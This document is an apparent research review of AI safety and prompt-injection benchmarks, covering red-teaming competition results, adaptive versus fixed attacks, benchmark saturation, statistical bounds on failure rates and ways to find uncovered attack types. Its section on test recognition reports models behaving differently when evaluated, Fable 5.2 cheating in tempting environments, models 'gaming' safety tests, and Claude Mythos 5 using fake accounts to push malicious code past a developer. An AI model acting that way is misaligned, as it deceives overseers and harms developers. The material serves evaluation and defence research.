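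The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. Some of this growth was repetition, because people could reuse a successful attack in another scenario. One person submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person hadn't entered, several models might have looked safer than they were.

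These rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. The organisers also turned off any safety filters around the models.

But attacks can also succeed more often than they did in the competition. OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants.

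CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the competition's results, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that competitions are particularly useful for testing models that already resist known static attacks. A fixed list of attacks may contain none that work on such a model.

### The case that resistance is general

Progress on known attacks still has some value. A model could resist them because it has learned to follow its user and to treat everything else it reads as information. That skill should also help against attacks nobody has written yet.

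Results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are consistent with this. OpenAI tests its models on known attacks planted in connectors, which link a model to outside services, and on stronger attacks in a similar format.

| Model | Known attacks resisted | Stronger attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

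Each model in the table resisted more of both the known attacks and the stronger ones than the model before it. But a model's score on the known attacks poorly predicted how high it would score on the stronger ones. GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all the known attacks but failed against more than two-fifths of the stronger ones.

The competition provides more direct evidence. Its organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models, turning the results of an open-ended search into a fixed test. The models ranked in broadly the same order as in the competition. Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding, and the other Claude models, Grok 4 and the GPT models again did better than most of the rest. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the worst model in the competition by a wide margin. In the replay, 45% of the attacks succeeded against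 it, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL and 51% against Nova 1 Premier.

Some of this agreement is built in, because the list came from the same competition and included attacks that had already beaten each model. How attacks transferred between models is stronger evidence. The 44 listed attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5, although they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time against other vulnerable models. So a model that resists the hardest attacks will usually resist the easier ones too, as you would expect if models differ mainly in one general kind of resistance. But testing a strong model on attacks that worked on weak models shows very little about how well it will resist harder ones.

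*SSP-Bench* (2026) compares how chatbots rank on fixed safety tests of harmful requests with how they rank on a benchmark that generates new adversarial prompts. The two rankings agreed strongly, with a correlation of 0.85, when the fixed score included only tests of whether a model refuses. When it also included tests of whether the model's output contains harmful content, the correlation was −0.04. However, the new prompts weren't written in response to any particular defence.

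Add-on detectors look much less consistent across benchmarks than models do. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), the ranks of 15 injection detectors barely correlated from one benchmark to another (0.01 to 0.31).

### Close rivals change places

The agreement between fixed and adaptive tests is also weaker for models of similar strength. Anthropic published both kinds of result in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The fixed test uses 1,130 attacks from a newer set of competition scenarios. These attacks were chosen because they worked on several models. In the three adaptive tests, attackers refine their methods by interacting with models. The table gives the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts for the fixed test, and the share of all attempts that succeeded for the adaptive tests. All the models used extended thinking and had no extra safeguards.

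| Model | Fixed list, within 15 attempts | Adaptive, coding | Adaptive, computer use | Adaptive, web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are practically tied on the fixed list, but in the browsing test, attacks succeeded about 34 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 came second on the fixed list but was almost as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 in the browsing test.

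The change of setting may explain some of this, because the fixed list mixes several kinds of work and each adaptive test covers only one. The attackers also differed. Anthropic's coding attacker had trained against older models, its computer-use attacker had trained on the test cases themselves, and professional red-teamers supplied the browsing attacks. A customer might never notice the differences in browsing, because with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, those attacks succeeded in one of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in none against the other three models.

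The three GPT-5.6 models rank in opposite orders on two tests. On Anthropic's fixed list, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack the same models through their tools, the average success rates were 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The gaps in the second test are small and might not appear again if it were repeated. Still, Luna had resisted all 40 of the original AgentDojo attacks and was the weakest of the three against Anthropic's list.

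## What does a near-perfect safety score still tell us?

GPT-5.6 Luna resisted all 40 original AgentDojo attacks but failed against seven of the rewritten ones. Near-perfect scores are now common. Ten of the twelve models that Li and colleagues tested had a 0% failure rate on InjecAgent, and three of the datasets in HELM Safety have average pass rates above 90%. Results like these can't help a buyer choose between the leading models, but they may still show something about how safe each model is.

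### Saturation means the leaders look alike

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and near the highest score achievable in practice. If the top models are tied well below that score, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model might still outperform them.

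The highest score a model can get on a benchmark is often below 100%. Some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys, and OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has tests that reject correct solutions. In a safety benchmark, if the judge wrongly marked 3% of safe responses as unsafe, even a model that always responded safely would score about 97%.

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the leaders are bunched. They take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divide it by an estimate of the gap's standard error on a test with n items:

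R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n]

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, the index is 0.93 on a test with 400 items and 0.70 on a test with 10,000. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high.

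That count depends on an unusual choice in the formula. The standard calculation divides by n, not √n, and would give the 10,000-item test an index of practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues used √n so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate. When they tried n instead, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stalled progress.

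Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this simple trend wasn't statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation includes test size. Keeping the test items private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

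These benchmarks mainly test abilities such as reasoning, coding and factual knowledge, and safety tests may saturate differently. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, points out that saturation also depends on which models are compared. A test that no longer distinguishes between this year's best models may still distinguish between small open models.

### Four explanations for a near-perfect score

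Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation can be good news for an ability such as arithmetic, because the models may have mastered the task. A near-perfect safety score could likewise mean that a model is robust. But it could also mean that the developer trained the model on the benchmark's categories and little else, that test items leaked into the training data, or that the model detects when it is being tested and behaves differently in use.

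Each explanation predicts a different pattern of failures once testers change something about the test.

| Explanation | New items in the listed categories | Categories or techniques not on the list | Listed harms in a realistic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robustness | Few failures | Few failures | Few failures |
| Training aimed at the listed categories | Few failures | More failures | Few failures |
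| Leaked test items | More failures | More failures | Few failures if the wording is unchanged |
| Recognition of the test | Few failures if they still look like a test | Few failures if they still look like a test | More failures |

The predictions only work if the new items are about as hard as the old ones. Young's newly written prompts were harder than the published ones, so the safety classifiers' lower scores on them aren't good evidence of leakage. Several explanations can be true at once. Luna's failures on the rewritten attacks fit both narrow training and leakage, because Chang and colleagues changed both the wording and the type of attack. A third set of attacks, with new wording but the original properties, would have helped separate the two explanations.

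Even real robustness may have little to do with safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose with general ability and training compute. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one without having done any safety work. The improvement can still be real, since a model that understands requests better may also recognise more of the harmful ones, but a rising score is poor evidence that a particular safety method worked.

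Later results don't show one general relationship between capability scores and safety robustness. Successive GPT-5 models resisted more planted instructions, whereas stronger web agents fell for more dark patterns in TrickyArena. Luna did worst of the three GPT-5.6 models on Anthropic's fixed list but slightly better than the other two against OpenAI's automated attacker. Ulurmak and Kurban still describe this relationship as under-characterised, partly because developers use different attacks, judges and numbers of attempts. Comparing models of similar ability with different safety training would be more informative than another correlation across all models.

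### Models that recognise the test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. Its December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al.), tracks how easily overseers can tell what AI agents are doing. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news article about the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

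That figure is easy to over-read, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and reject the idea, or accept it and behave no differently. If the same model also wondered about this in 96% of its real work, wondering would be a habit and not a sign that it can tell tests from real use. In an earlier case study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at both models' ability to distinguish the two and their tendency to do so.

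Anthropic has published a figure that is closer to behaviour. Its investigators looked inside the model during automated audits, and a judge rated whether signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they were connected in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of the direction or size of the effect. Without that, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the model's safety results by a lot or hardly at all.

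A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, shows how a tester could check whether a model scores well partly because it recognises the test. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the model almost never cheated in most of the environments built to tempt it. In one where it did, adding a line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. The post calls its results very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. Still, near-zero cheating in most environments and a large effect from one added line are what you would expect if recognition explained part of the score.

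Recognizing a safety test doesn't always improve a model's score. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how OpenAI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it a correct or an incorrect purpose for the evaluation shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. So a model that knows it is being tested may be trying to pass, and may misjudge what counts as passing.

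In one UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real developer by using fake accounts to apply pressure. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. Chinese models show test awareness too. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, they went from almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

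A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested probably matters less for simple refusal benchmarks than for tests of AI agents. A model has the same reason to refuse a plain request for help with a nerve agent whether the request comes from a tester or a real attacker. But an AI agent that could take a shortcut unnoticed has more reason to act differently depending on whether anyone is checking.

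### What zero failures in 520 prompts can support

Suppose a model is robust in the ordinary sense and the test is fair. A perfect score still doesn't mean that its failure rate is zero. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, and the trials are independent, the chance of n prompts with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

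p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, 3/n is 0.577%, or one in 173. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact bound on the failure rate as 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a failure rate above this bound would have less than a 5% chance of getting through all 520 prompts without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.57%, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 failures.

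The bound is much weaker for each category. If the 520 prompts were spread evenly over ten categories, no failures on a category's 52 prompts would only bound its failure rate at 5.6%. With AILuminate's 1,000 requests per hazard, no failures on a hazard would bound its failure rate at 0.3%. But a system can earn the top grade with 12 failures in 12,000 requests, and if all 12 concerned the same hazard, the failure rate for that hazard would be 1.2%.

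More importantly, the bound only applies to prompts drawn the same way as the tested ones. Benchmark prompts aren't a random sample of the requests a model will receive, so a score on them can't be generalised to those requests the way a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters can be generalised to the electorate. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, because most of the real queries were presumably innocent. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

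The calculation gives no bound on the failure rate for an untested category. If 20% of the attacks that a system faces are of untested kinds, as in the earlier example, the system could pass all 520 prompts and still have a true failure rate as high as about 20.5%.

### A ladder of claims

In the July 2026 paper, Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, argues against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. Kaur sets out which claims a clean result can support and how many prompts each claim needs. Most of the claims involve comparing the possibility that the model fails at some worrying rate with the possibility that it fails at half that rate. A clean result is more likely at the lower rate, so it shifts the odds towards the lower rate.

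Each column of the table is a different worrying rate, and the entries are the numbers of clean, independent trials needed.

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below some stated bound, with 95% confidence | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds of the worrying rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the worrying rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
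| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Suppose a tester initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the worrying rate falls from 50% to about 7% if that rate is 1%, but only to 44% if it is 0.1% and 49% if it is 0.01%. A clean run is weak evidence against a rare failure because the tester would have expected a clean run either way. For some catastrophic harms, one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts could be too many. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the practical limit and concludes that below a certain failure rate, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

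The overall pattern is convincing, but the exact numbers depend on several assumptions. One is that the acceptable failure rate is half the worrying rate. With a worrying rate of 1%, a tenfold change in the odds then takes 458 prompts. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the worrying rate, it would take 255, and if it were nine-tenths, about 2,280. The tester also chooses both rates. Kaur sometimes refers to a category's "base rate" of 1%, as if the tester already knew the failure rate that the test is meant to measure. The columns make more sense as failure rates that a developer wants to rule out.

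Independence is harder to defend. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. With 25 per template, it is about 2%. (Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clusters.)

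Test recognition could distort the calculation far more than shared templates do. If a model recognizes early on that it is being tested and then refuses everything, 520 refusals may reflect one decision. Kaur argues that this possibility would make certification harder, although the table is based on the assumption that this does not happen.

Scoring errors also matter because the failure rate in the table includes only failures that the judge would detect. If the judge misses half of the unsafe responses, the bound of 0.57% on detected failures becomes about 1.1% for actual failures.

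Developers also have to say what they are counting. For Claude 2, released in 2023, Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five responses each and reported failures on four of the prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts affected is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and nobody can calculate the failure rate per response because Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one simple harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

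The ladder also applies to adaptive attacks, but a whole campaign counts as one trial because each attempt depends on the ones before it. One failed campaign can still be strong evidence of safety. Suppose an attack method breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence against a failure rate of 0.1%. Kaur invented these figures, and real ones are scarce. To estimate them, testers would have to try the method on models they already know to be vulnerable and on acceptable ones. If the method broke 90% of both kinds, it would have a high attack success rate, but its failure against a new model would be no evidence of safety.

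### Regressions and weaker models

A saturated benchmark is still useful for detecting regressions. Developers change their models often, and an update meant to make a model more helpful can also weaken its refusals. If the failure rate on AdvBench-like prompts rose from nearly zero to 1%, a run of 520 prompts would include at least one failure 99.5% of the time. If it rose only to 0.1%, the same run would have no failures about 59% of the time. A developer can therefore treat any new failure as a reason to investigate, but a clean run doesn't rule out a small regression, or one in a category the benchmark lacks.

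The same tests can also screen out weak models. InjecAgent couldn't distinguish between the leading models, but it clearly identified Llama 4 Maverick as weak. Models altered to stop refusing are even easier to spot. A company considering dozens of small or modified models can use a cheap test to reject the worst of them and reserve more expensive testing for the rest.

Near-perfect scores are a weak basis for ranking the top models. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a tester would need 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. None of the eight test sets that Kaur examined reaches 80%, so a company that picks a model with one failure over a model with three is mostly choosing at random.

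## How can a benchmark look for what its categories miss?

Finding failures that a benchmark doesn't test for requires looking outside its categories, which few designers do. A January 2026 review by Yu and colleagues sorts 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk each one tests.

They searched a preprint library and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers that combined "benchmark" with words such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". After they had coded 160 benchmarks, new batches of 10 to 15 added no new patterns, and they stopped at 210. One researcher coded each benchmark and another checked the result, but they describe the exact counts as only indicative.

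One scheme, named after the former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them.

| Type of risk | Meaning | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | People watch for it and understand it | Toxic language, published jailbreaks | 170 |
| Known unknowns | People expect it but don't fully understand it | New jailbreaks of a familiar type | 33 |
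| Unknown knowns | Researchers understand it, but safety testers overlook it | Failures on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Nobody foresaw it | Herd behaviour in groups of AI agents | 2 |

The last row is bound to be small, because a risk stops being unknown once someone has written a test for it. The two benchmarks in that row are there because their designers explored and found something unexpected. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out, which is more informative than the size of the last row.

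The review's first three recommendations address these gaps. Designers should document the blind spots they know about. They should also use more open-ended methods, such as programs that keep altering prompts, tests written by language models, and simulations with several agents. Finally, they should treat some familiar machine-learning problems as safety problems, including biased labelling and test items that leak into training data. The third recommendation is probably the easiest source of new categories, since much of the research already exists.

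Yu and colleagues also provided a 37-item checklist and tried it on AIR-Bench, the benchmark based on laws and company policies. AIR-Bench fully met seven items, partly met 15 and did not meet 15. It did well at comparing its coverage with that of older benchmarks, but it had no established way for outsiders to contribute new risks.

### Declaring scope on a shared grid

A designer can start from a grid that also fits other benchmarks, such as the nine attack properties or the 24 cells of aims and techniques, then label every test case and publish the number of cases in each category and combination, including zeros. Under the checklist from Chang and colleagues, the designer also gives the reason for each exclusion, which may be a deliberate choice, a limit of the test software or unfinished work.

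Developers of defences would use the same grid to report which attacks they had tested and which they considered out of scope. A company building an email assistant would mark the attacks that could reach it, then check whether any of those attacks fell outside the stated coverage of every available defence.

The reason a cell is empty matters because some empty cells are less worrying than others. Iyer and colleagues found no published attack types for five of their 24 cells. They think that attacks in two of those five would have to get past two layers of defence at once.

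Labelling test cases takes much more effort than listing exclusions. Chang and colleagues had language models label 1,049 cases. Simple rules settled whether an attack was in one piece and whether a person could read it directly, but whether it concerned the user's task was harder for the models to label. When Iyer and colleagues had a second model relabel 200 attacks, it assigned the same cell 80.5% of the time. With that much disagreement, a cell with only one or two test cases may not be covered at all.

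### Generating cases for empty combinations

Once the grid shows a gap, a language model can help fill it. Chang and colleagues used this method to rewrite their 40 AgentDojo attacks. Their program takes an existing test case and a missing combination of properties, then checks whether the test environment can support that combination. A model changes the case as little as possible, and a separate labelling step checks that the new case has the intended properties. If it doesn't, the program tries again. It succeeded on the first attempt for 35 of the 40 cases and within three attempts for the rest. Generation cost about two US cents, presumably per case.

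Only the text is this easy to produce. To test attacks on an agent's memory, a designer needs an agent that has one. The program can describe how to hide text from a user, but it doesn't build the page, and it can't change which sources a system trusts. A designer with a small budget will therefore tend to test the easy combinations and skip the difficult ones, where most of the gaps are.

The labelling step also doesn't check whether a new case is realistic or as hard as the original. The program can only fill gaps in the existing grid. None of the grid's nine properties concerns the medium of an attack, so the program could fill every gap without including an attack hidden in an image.

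### Reporting held-out results beside the average

A benchmark designer can choose several attack families before testing begins, keep them from developers, and report the failure rate for each held-out family next to the ordinary score. If the designer can retrain the system, as with a small classifier, this can be a true leave-out test. With a commercial model, "held out" means only that the designer hasn't published the cases.

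Kaur includes held-out attack families in a 22-row reporting template that a tester would complete for each harm category. Other rows cover the exact numbers of failures and trials, what counts as a trial, and how far the test prompts differ from those in real use. Kaur also wants developers to register their categories and decision rules in advance, which would make it harder to drop an embarrassing result.

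Suppose a model fails on 2% of familiar attacks, and on 3%, 10% and 35% of attacks in three held-out families. The three held-out rates average 16%, but a reader needs to see all three, because a new family could resemble any of them or none.

The main drawback of held-out families is that the designer has to keep replacing them. Developers have to know about a weakness to fix it, but once they start working on a family, it is no longer held out.

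### Keeping an "other" category open

A benchmark can also have an "other" category for failures that fit none of its named categories. The designers collect these from incident reports, user complaints and free red teaming, in which testers choose their own targets. They review them regularly, and when several are similar, they create a new category and write tests for it. If the share of reports filed under "other" keeps rising, the list of categories is probably going out of date.

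To encourage contributions, Yu and colleagues suggest a public submission portal that credits contributors and records which version of the benchmark includes their work. They also recommend grouping cases both by subject and by how models respond. In one study they describe, prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" separated into groups such as planning and role-play. A reviewer sorting by subject could easily have missed some harmless prompts that led to harmful responses, but these were grouped with known unsafe prompts.

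Automated attackers can find far more failures than people can, but those failures may be very similar. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs of an adaptive attacker. By round 12, the attacker succeeded more often than at the start, but its attacks on any one target behaviour were 37% to 39% less varied, and more of them were framed as hypothetical questions. The loss of variety was smaller after the researchers adjusted for attack length.

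*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's paper on its automated attacker, acknowledges that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that the program misses. One possible remedy is to reward variety. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores attackers partly on how much the attacks they find differ from known ones. However, its coverage score counts only six threat categories, all fixed in advance.

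An open category needs staff to read and sort the reports. It will also underrepresent harms that users enjoy or never notice, such as mild flattery.

### Renewing or hiding test items

A designer can keep test items secret, replace them periodically, or both. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep held-out test sets under controlled access, because public ones eventually saturate.

Keeping test items secret or replacing them doesn't by itself widen a benchmark's coverage. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the items for errors or bias, and replacing items means writing and reviewing new ones.

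### How many kinds of attack has nobody found?

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species they haven't seen. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) recounts how the naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years. He caught 118 species only once, 74 twice and 44 three times. So many single catches suggest that he had missed plenty of other species. To estimate how many new species another two years would bring, the statisticians I. J. Good and George Toulmin added the number of species seen once, subtracted the number seen twice, added the number seen three times, and so on. For Corbet's butterflies, this gives about 75 new species.

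A simpler formula estimates the chance that the next catch belongs to a new species. Good developed it with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014). If f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the total number of observations, then

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

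Suppose red-teamers have made 200 successful attacks, and 12 of these are each the only one of their type. The estimated chance that the next successful attack is of a new type is 12/200, or 6%. This estimate comes from picking one of the 200 attacks at random and treating it as the latest. Its type would have been new only if none of the other 199 shared it, which is true of 12 attacks.

The estimate is rough even in ideal conditions. Chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 single attacks instead of 12, which would give 4% or 8%. The estimate also doesn't show how many undiscovered types there are or how harmful each one is. The 6% could consist of a dozen types that each account for 0.5% of attacks, or hundreds of much rarer ones.

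Software testers already use this idea. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that a tester can use the formula to estimate the chance that an attacker will find a vulnerability the tester missed. The estimate holds only if the attacker's resources and the efficiency of the attacker's tool are similar to the tester's or lower.

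Nobody appears to have published an application to AI red teaming. The closest work concerns the variety of a model's own answers. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers the same question 15 times, and estimates how likely the model is to give an answer with a meaning not yet seen. *SENECA* (2026) makes similar estimates from small samples to help detect incorrect answers.

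### The estimate depends on what counts as a type

Unlike butterfly species, types of attack have boundaries that people choose. The table shows how the estimate for the same 200 attacks changes with that choice.

| How the testers sort the attacks | Types seen once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| Six broad techniques, each with many attacks | 0 | 0% |
| Original types, with five of the single attacks merged into a common type | 7 | 3.5% |
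| Original types | 12 | 6% |
| Original types, with one type of ten attacks split into ten | 22 | 11% |
| Every distinct wording is a type | 200 | 100% |

Real attacks can also be sorted more or less finely. Iyer and colleagues, for example, sorted the same attacks into both 507 types and 24 cells. A sensible rule would be to separate two attacks only if a defence could stop one and miss the other, which is close to how Chang and colleagues chose their nine properties. Under that rule, an estimate of 6% would mean a 6% chance that the next successful attack needs a defence nobody has considered.

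Iyer and colleagues also measured novelty directly and found that about 18% of newly reported attacks extended their taxonomy, down from a peak of 27% in late 2023. The rate was 34% for attacks that disrupt a service and 40% for attacks that extract information, compared with 11% for methods of generating attacks. But researchers tend to publish an attack because it is new, so criminals' attacks are probably less novel on average. The software that processed the papers was also more likely to miss little-known attacks, which is one reason Iyer and colleagues call the 18% an apparent rate.

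### Attackers don't choose at random

The formula assumes that every observation is drawn independently from the same pool (*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, 2011). Red-teamers break this assumption whenever they learn from earlier attempts.

If they add 100 more copies of a common attack, n rises to 300 and the estimate drops from 6% to 4%, although nobody has learned anything about undiscovered attacks. An automated attacker that keeps repeating a few successful methods has the same effect. The estimate can also be wrong after a developer blocks the known attacks, because people then have a reason to try something else and the next success is much more likely to be new. More refined estimators, such as the one in *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), don't solve this problem because they also need a random sample.

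Counting testers instead of attacks would help. Suppose the 200 successful attacks came from 40 people who worked separately and made five each. Besides the 12 types that appear once, suppose eight types appear several times, but each comes from only one person. Only one tester found each of these 20 types, so the next tester should find about 20/40, or 0.5, new types. That is one new type for every ten successful attacks, compared with one in 17 under the original count. Kaur treats a whole adaptive campaign as one trial for much the same reason.

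This version still works only if the next tester resembles the first 40. It could help an organiser decide when hiring more testers with similar skills is no longer worthwhile, but it can't predict what an attacker with more funding or different expertise would find.

### More categories mean fewer tests in each

Even if designers discover new categories, they need enough requests to test each one. The table divides 12,000 requests, the size of AILuminate's official test set, among different numbers of categories. The last column gives the highest failure rate that would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with no observed failures in one category.

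| Categories | Requests in each | Failure rate still possible in each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 120 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 314 (as in AIR-Bench) | 38 | 7.6% |
| 512 (all combinations of nine attack properties) | 23 | 12.2% |

Small categories also produce false alarms. If a model fails on 1% of requests of every kind, about two of the 120 categories will have four or more failures by chance. A reader who looked only at those categories would wrongly conclude that the model had serious weaknesses in them. A designer can avoid many of these false alarms by keeping broad categories for the published score, using finer labels to spot possible weaknesses, and then writing new tests to confirm them.

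Revising the categories creates another problem, because a change in score may come from the new tests rather than the model, as with DarkBench+. A designer can keep a fixed core of tests, rotate the rest, and run the old and new versions on the same models. But developers will gradually adapt to the core, so it will become less useful as a test of safety even though it keeps scores comparable. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the version of every part of the test, including the judge model and its instructions.

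### Most of the interviewed developers don't update their benchmarks

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. He estimates an "expiration date" for each dataset he publishes, because he expects AI companies to train on prompts as soon as they are public. The other four hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

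Some benchmark developers knew that benchmarks go out of date but had little time, money or incentive to update them. One had put his benchmark online, presented it at a conference and planned to maintain it, but he lost the incentive because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using it. Another worked on mental health, where new data was hard to obtain and even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. His team needed group training sessions and several rounds of labelling.

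The industry participants used internal tests rather than published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They kept changing these tests in response to red teaming, user logs and feedback. The tests may well detect new kinds of failure sooner than public benchmarks do, but outsiders rarely see them.

Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, can't represent the field, but their accounts suggest that cheaper practices are more likely to spread. A designer can declare a benchmark's scope once, at publication, while reviewing an "other" category and replacing test items take continuing work that someone has to fund. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could collect information on how benchmarks are used. They also want researchers and companies to agree on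 when a benchmark needs revision or retirement.

### Would coverage targets bring false comfort?

Every taxonomy is finite, so a benchmark can cover all of its categories and still miss an important kind of failure. A coverage target could make this worse, because designers could meet it by putting one easy test in each category or by choosing categories that suit the tests they already have. Buyers might then take "100% coverage" to mean that there are no other failures to find.

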